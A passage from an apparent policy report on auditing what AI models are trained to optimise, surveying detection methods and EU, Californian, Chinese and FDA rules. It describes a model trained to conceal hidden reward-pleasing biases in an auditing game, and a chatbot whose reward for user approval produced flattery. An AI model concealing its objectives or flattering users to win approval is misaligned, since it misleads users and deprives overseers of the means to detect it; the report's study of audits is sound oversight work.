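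The method works because training leaves traces in unrelated contexts. A model that has learned a lot about baking may give "cake" a slightly higher score in the middle of a news report. That score is still far too low for the word to appear in an answer, so a tester can detect the change from the scores but not from the answers.

Kocher and colleagues tried the method on the open copy of the auditing game's model, after it had been trained in concealment. The top tokens included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language that features in one of the model's 52 biases) and several forms of "AI", the theme common to all the biases. Together, the tokens related to at least a third of the biases. Spanish and multilingual text produced more tokens, about colours, which matched a bias that applies only to answers in Spanish. An auditor therefore has to guess which kinds of text might matter.

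A list of tokens gives an auditor topics to investigate and little else. An auditor who sees "chocolate" cannot tell whether the model recommends chocolate or avoids it, or that it does so to please a grader. For Tern's change in May, the list might contain words of praise, which would suggest flattery but not a weight of 50 per cent. The method also requires the full set of scores, far more than an API that returns 20 log probabilities per token provides, and the developer must still have the old version. A register could help by requiring developers to keep each replaced snapshot available to auditors for a few years.

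Auditors who have the weights can also compare models' internal activity. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, used this method to check whether anyone had weakened a model's safety training. It classified 10 of 14 models correctly, but it cannot detect retraining that changes behaviour without changing the pattern of activity.

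### Recovering objectives from the training run

The method that comes closest to naming an objective needs the most access. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, start from the reward signal and from copies of the model saved at intervals during training, known as checkpoints. Their system, Obj-Disco, builds up a description of the reward in plain language:

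1. It collects answers to the same prompts from every checkpoint and finds the prompts where its current description predicts the reward worst.
2. A language model reads how the answers to those prompts changed during training and proposes objectives that might explain it, such as "increase response length and verbosity".
3. The system keeps the proposal that most improves the prediction, provided that several other language models score answers on it consistently and that those scores follow a regular trend during training.
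4. It gives each objective a weight and repeats the process until it reaches a set number of rounds or objectives.

To test the descriptions, Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin trained fresh models on them. In all their settings, these models earned more than 90 per cent of the original models' reward. A harder test used a public reward model designed to promote helpfulness. In one run, Obj-Disco found that it rewarded specific and clear advice, longer answers, and greater "permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts". Across 34 runs, the system identified an undesirable objective, such as this permissiveness, in 58.8 per cent. A simpler method that checked a fixed list of 15 objectives did so in 44.1 per cent, and showing a language model a random sample of answers never identified one.

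Obj-Disco may be useful even to an auditor who already has the reward signal and can read its weights, because the signal is often itself a trained model and its name may describe poorly what it favours. A registry entry reading "100 per cent helpfulness" would have been an honest account of that public reward model, but readers would not have learned about the permissiveness. Auditors could use Obj-Disco to test whether an entry's plain-language aim matches the signal behind it.

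The system found the undesirable behaviour in three of four trials when it used all the saved checkpoints, but in only one of four when it used just the first and last. A developer that deletes its intermediate checkpoints would therefore weaken such an audit without breaking any rule now proposed for a registry. The results also depend on language models as judges. Because the method misses a known problem in four out of ten runs, it cannot clear a developer of suspicion.

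### What each level of access allows

More access to a model does not always help an auditor, and more testing can sometimes replace it. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied the auditors' size, how much of a model they could see and how many questions they could ask. Asking more questions helped more than seeing the model's internals when the auditors estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people. Seeing the internals was decisive when they had to detect whether a developer had passed off the answer to one input as the answer to another. None of the tasks involved finding an objective, and two of the three used only very small models, but the pattern fits the evidence from change detection. An outsider can measure a rise in flattery by asking more questions, but needs to see inside the system if the developer might be tampering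 with the evidence.

The table starts with what any customer has. Embedded assessors could in principle have everything in it, depending on their agreement with the company.

| What the outsider has | Method | What the outsider can conclude | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the answers | Model equality testing, border inputs, ordinary chat | The answers have changed; the model has an obvious new habit, such as flattery | Why it changed; behaviour that few users ever see |
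| Log probabilities for the likeliest tokens | Log-probability tracking | Something has changed, even very slightly | Whether the cause was training, the system prompt or the hardware |
| Control of the prompt format | *AuditBench*'s best tools | The model has a particular concealed behaviour, in just over half of test runs | Whether the developer aimed for that behaviour |
| Full logits of the old and new versions | Diff Mining | Training strengthened certain topics | The size, direction and purpose of the change |
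| Weights | Analysis of internal activity | Certain behaviours share an internal cause, or someone has probably altered the safety training | Changes that leave the internal pattern intact |
| Weights and training data | The 2025 auditing game | The model pursues a particular hidden objective, if the data contain traces of it | Reward weights that the data do not reveal |
| Reward signal and training checkpoints | Obj-Disco | Roughly what the reward favoured, and how strongly | Why the developer chose that reward, or released that candidate |
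| Launch records and staff | Reading and interviews | Which metric decided the release | Anything that nobody recorded or is willing to disclose |

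## What current law would reach

Outsiders can rarely see a company's reward settings or launch records, but a regulator can order the company to hand them over. If the law already requires developers to write down their objectives and report changes, a registry would add little. The rules that come closest to requiring this are the European Union's AI Act, two California laws, China's algorithm registry and the US system for approving updates to AI medical devices.

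### What the AI Act makes developers record

The AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to keep technical documentation. These are models that can perform many different tasks, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. The documentation must include "what the model is designed to optimise for" and, where applicable, "the relevance of the different parameters", as reproduced in SpringLex's *Annex XI Technical documentation referred to in Article 53(1), point (a)*.

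The first phrase directly requires developers to document the objective. The second is ambiguous. In machine learning, "parameters" usually means a model's billions of weights, and no company could explain the relevance of each. If regulators read the word to include the reward settings, developers would have to document how much each signal counts.

Most large developers comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. The Act still binds companies that have not signed, and *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) predicts that they will receive more requests for information.

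The Code includes a template, the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. In one field, the developer gives a general description of the training process, including what the model is designed to optimise for, in a recommended 400 words. The sample answer describes a model that learns to predict the next word and is then "post-trained on a dataset of human preferences" to make it more useful. That answer would have been true of Tern, the invented chatbot, both in March, when users' approval counted for 20 per cent of the reward, and in May, when it counted for 50. In a second field, the developer explains how and why it made its key design choices, in about 200 words. A conscientious developer could explain the new weighting there, but is not asked for figures.

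The European Commission's *Transparency Chapter* commits signatories to updating this documentation to reflect "relevant changes", including new versions of the same model, and to keeping the old versions until ten years after the model's release. This archive could show when an objective changed, but the chapter sets no deadline for updates, and the developer holds the archive. Signatories also promise to protect the records from "unintended alterations", but that promise would not stop a company from rewriting an old entry on purpose. If the company had to lodge a hash of each entry with the regulator, the regulator could detect the rewrite.

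Few people can read the documentation. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, sees it only on request. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary, and the Office must keep the answers confidential. The Code encourages but does not require companies to publish any of it. Businesses that build products on a model receive some fields of the form, but not the one about optimisation. They can report suspected breaches through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), but they would have to suspect an error in the optimisation entry without seeing it.

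### Specifications sent to the AI Office

The Act sets stricter rules for models with *systemic risk*, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations has such risk. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* commits signatories to give the AI Office a Model Report by the time they release such a model. Under Measure 7.1, the report specifies how the company intends the model to behave, including its principles, their order of priority, the topics it should refuse and the system prompt. It also describes the training method in general terms and lists the versions in use.

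Another part of the Model Report resembles prespecification. In it, signatories outline the techniques they intend to use to develop the model over the next six months, and how future versions may differ in abilities and tendencies. The AI Office then holds a dated statement of plans that the company cannot quietly edit. But the outline is again high-level, and the Code treats such plans as subject to change.

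The report must also explain the decision to release the model, but only in terms of risk. A company that preferred one candidate model for its return rate could truthfully explain why that model was safe enough without mentioning return rates.

The duty to submit a specification may also cover only part of a model's intended behaviour. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan, 2026) argues that the duty is meant to help the AI Office judge whether a company's safeguards match its model's systemic risks, so companies need to include only the intended behaviour that significantly affects those risks. They could leave out a rule about upselling, for example. Chan reads the duty more broadly for system prompts, and thinks companies must submit the prompts for all their own products that use the model. xAI would have to submit the prompt for Grok's chatbot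 as well as the one for its API. Chan suggests that the AI Office compare submitted prompts with those that users have extracted, and look for unstated intentions in advertisements and safety tests. The Code does not settle any of these questions, and Chan's brief is one researcher's interpretation.

Measure 7.6 requires signatories to update a Model Report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for the model's safety. One example is further post-training that materially changes the model's tendencies. A signatory that makes such a change deliberately must finish a new risk assessment and update the report before releasing the new version. Signatories must send the AI Office the update, with a changelog that explains what changed and why, within five business days of approving it internally.

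This rule depends on the developer's judgement of the risk, whereas Abraham and Bucknall's component trigger would apply to any change of system prompt or routing policy. A developer that expects a new reward signal to be harmless can release it without telling anyone. It must still update the report on its most capable models every six months, unless their abilities and tendencies have not changed or another exception applies. If Tern were such a model and its developer filed a report on 2 March, the next would be due by 2 September. The AI Office could then learn of the May and July changes five days before the developer reversed them.

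Routing is better covered. Signatories must keep a detailed description of how the model fits into their products and how the software components work together, and must show it to the AI Office on request. The public sees much less, because signatories publish summaries of their Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove sensitive commercial information.

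### What the AI Office can do, and has done

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models and order companies to correct, restrict or withdraw them, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog. It can also ask for source code when it evaluates a model, according to Christoph. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

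The office can also question employees during an investigation (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). This may be its most useful power for investigating launch metrics, since the public learned of the return rate's role in the GPT-4o update through employees. Employees can also report possible violations of the Act on their own initiative, using the confidential whistleblower tool announced in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). However, choosing a model for its return rate is not obviously a violation.

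The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release, according to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. By late November it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. None of the reported questions concerned what companies train their models to achieve, and no fines are publicly known.

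There is little evidence of how well companies comply. Developers must publish a summary of their training data, which outsiders can check, and Euractiv found that many had supplied only cursory information or none. Outsiders cannot check the confidential entries about objectives. Uuk describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complain that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and urge the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

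The AI Office would need more staff to do that. In July, it had 145 people, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed adding 38 more people. Soares reports that this expansion still depends on the EU's 2027 budget, although McNeil presents it as already under way. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had recommended 100 people for the safety unit alone. With its current staff, the office could examine a handful of objectives closely but could not follow every monthly update from every developer.

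For *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants, the main duties have not yet begun. Under Annex IV of the Act, their developers will also have to document what a system is designed to optimise for. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that legislators postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Systems sold before the December 2027 deadline will be covered only if their developers substantially modify them afterwards. Until that deadline, the developer of a hiring tool could switch from selecting for good performance to selecting for people who rarely resign, and these rules would not require it to record the change.

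### California, and Washington as a customer

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, but the law doesn't define "substantially modified". The report must list the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk.

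The list of intended uses is the item closest to an objective, but an entry such as "answering questions and drafting text" would describe a chatbot accurately whether its developer rewarded candour or flattery.

SB 53 is stricter about safety frameworks. If a large developer materially modifies its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This requirement is directly relevant to the silent revisions that Zhu counted. But the law doesn't require a list of edits, so a company could justify a revision in general terms without mentioning every commitment it weakened. Only the state's attorney general can enforce SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

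AB 2013, California's law on training data, covers objectives indirectly because it requires a public summary that explains how the datasets further the system's intended purpose. Adding a reward signal often requires new data, such as users' ratings, which might then appear in the summary, but changing the weight of an existing signal requires no new data.

Under consumer law, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims, including a false advertisement about how a developer chose its chatbot. But that law does not require a company to state its launch metric.

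The US government can also ask questions as a buyer. Chan describes an executive order that requires federal agencies to buy language models that are truthful and open about ideological judgements. Official guidance suggests that agencies ask vendors whether they did anything that would affect the factual accuracy of a model's output. Rewarding a model for users' approval could plausibly count, because a model that learns to agree with people will sometimes agree with their mistakes. The vendor's answer would go to the agency, not the public, and an agency that didn't ask might never learn of the change.

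### China's algorithm registry

China already runs a public registry that includes an algorithm's purpose. Its 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms apply to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, and later rules extended the filing duty to generative AI. A company must file within ten working days of launching a service. It submits the algorithm's type and field of use, a self-assessment report, and a text for publication that describes how the algorithm works and its "purpose and intent". If any of this information changes, the company must update the entry within ten working days. The regulator publishes the text, but only officials read the self-assessment. It also issues a number that the company must display.

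The registry has dated, public entries, which the EU and California lack, but the purpose a company publishes can be extremely broad. A video app might state that its algorithm helps users find content they enjoy. If the company then started ranking videos by how long they kept people watching, it could leave that statement unchanged. It would have a reason to do so, because the same provisions forbid algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending.

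The deadlines further weaken the registry as a form of prespecification, because a company can file after launch, when it has already seen how users respond. The fines are small, at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000), and regulators impose them only if a company refuses to correct a problem or the case is serious. Regulators can also suspend a service from posting new content or cancel a registration that a company obtained with false information, which would hurt a large platform much more. We found no audit that compares the published purposes with what the algorithms optimise.

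### Medical devices and changes approved in advance

The nearest working example of registering changes beforehand is the FDA's system for AI medical devices. A manufacturer normally has to apply to the FDA again before it changes an authorised device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For software that improves with each round of retraining, this would mean constant applications. In December 2022 Congress therefore wrote into law the *predetermined change control plan*, which a manufacturer submits along with the device. The FDA's guidance asks for three parts:

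1. A *description of modifications* lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The FDA advises keeping the list short.
2. A *modification protocol* sets out, for each change, which data the manufacturer will use, how it will retrain the software, which tests the new version must pass and how users will learn of the update.
3. An *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

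The FDA reviews the plan and authorises it with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application if it follows the protocol and keeps records that inspectors can examine.

In a hypothetical case, the FDA authorises a program that flags possible strokes on brain scans. The authorisation includes a plan that allows retraining on images from new brands of scanner. Each new version must catch at least 90 per cent of strokes and correctly clear at least 85 per cent of healthy patients. A version that scores 92 and 86 per cent can go to hospitals without a new authorisation.

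Another version catches 95 per cent of strokes but clears only 78 per cent of healthy patients. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have had a stroke, it would find five more strokes than a version that just met the minimum, and raise 63 more false alarms. The manufacturer cannot release it under the plan, even if both the manufacturer and doctors think the exchange is a good one, because that would change the balance between missed strokes and false alarms after seeing the results. Setting the balance between quality and approval in a chatbot's reward is the same kind of choice.

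The ordinary rules apply to any change outside the plan. The manufacturer has to judge whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and apply to the FDA if so. Changing the plan itself also generally requires a new review. A manufacturer that departs from its plan without the authorisation it needs is selling an "adulterated and misbranded" device, which the FDA can seize or ask a court to ban. The guidance also recommends a public summary of each plan, so doctors can see which changes to expect.

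A change control plan mainly sets how a device must perform. Unless the protocol also fixes the training formula, a manufacturer could change what the software optimises and stay within the plan as long as each version passed the required tests. That is tolerable for a stroke detector, because later scans and examinations usually show whether the patient had a stroke. Most chatbot conversations have no agreed right answer to check against. No known audit has checked whether manufacturers keep to their plans, and it would be unwise to assume that they all do, because the FDA has seldom enforced the rules on reporting trial results.

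A narrower plan could still work for a chatbot. Tern's developer might register in advance that it will keep the weight on approval between 10 and 25 per cent, and that no version may flatter users in more than 5 per cent of an auditor's secret test conversations. It could then make routine adjustments without filing anything, but the move to 50 per cent would need a new entry before release. The plan would rely heavily on the auditor's test, because even a change from 10 to 20 per cent, which is within that range, can be enough to make a flattering reply win.

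### The April 2025 signal under each regime

None of the AI rules above required OpenAI to report the reward signal it added to GPT-4o in April 2025. The EU's obligations for general-purpose models began that August, and models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Californian laws took effect in 2026, ChatGPT is not officially available in China, and the FDA had not authorised it as a medical device. The table therefore assumes that OpenAI made the same change today to a model that each regime fully covered.

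| Regime | Would OpenAI have to file the new signal? | Who would see it? | When? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation | Probably, unless a general phrase already covered it | The AI Office, if it asked | No fixed deadline |
| EU Model Report | Only if OpenAI judged that the change materially affected the case for safety | The AI Office | Before release if so; otherwise perhaps at the next six-monthly update |
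| California, SB 53 | No | Nobody | – |
| California, AB 2013 | Possibly, as a new source of training data | Anyone | Before release, if the update was substantial |
| US federal purchasing | Only if an agency asked | That agency | When it asked |
| China's registry | Perhaps in the self-assessment, hardly in the published purpose | The regulator | Within ten working days |
| FDA change control plan | Yes, if the plan did not list it and it could significantly affect safety | The FDA | Before release |

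The Model Report is the hardest case to judge. The Code defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion" of people's behaviour or beliefs, and unplanned flattery is hard to call strategic. But under the Code, companies should also consider public mental health when they identify risks, and this model validated users' doubts and urged impulsive actions. Once OpenAI had seen that behaviour, it would have had good reason to update its report. Before the release, it expected a subtle change and had no test for sycophancy, so it would probably have concluded in good faith that it had nothing to file.

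The FDA's system depends less on that kind of foresight. A new reward signal not on the list would fall outside the plan whether or not anyone expected it to lead to flattery. OpenAI would still have been the first to judge whether the change was significant, but it would have had to record its reasons, and an inspector could have read them later.

Deadlines that run from the release would not have helped here, because OpenAI withdrew the update and disclosed the signal within a week, and a Chinese filing could have arrived later. If the flattery had been too slight for users to notice, the most likely record of the new signal under any of these regimes would have been a sentence about human preferences in a file the AI Office had not requested. That file would not have included the return rate that helped HH win.
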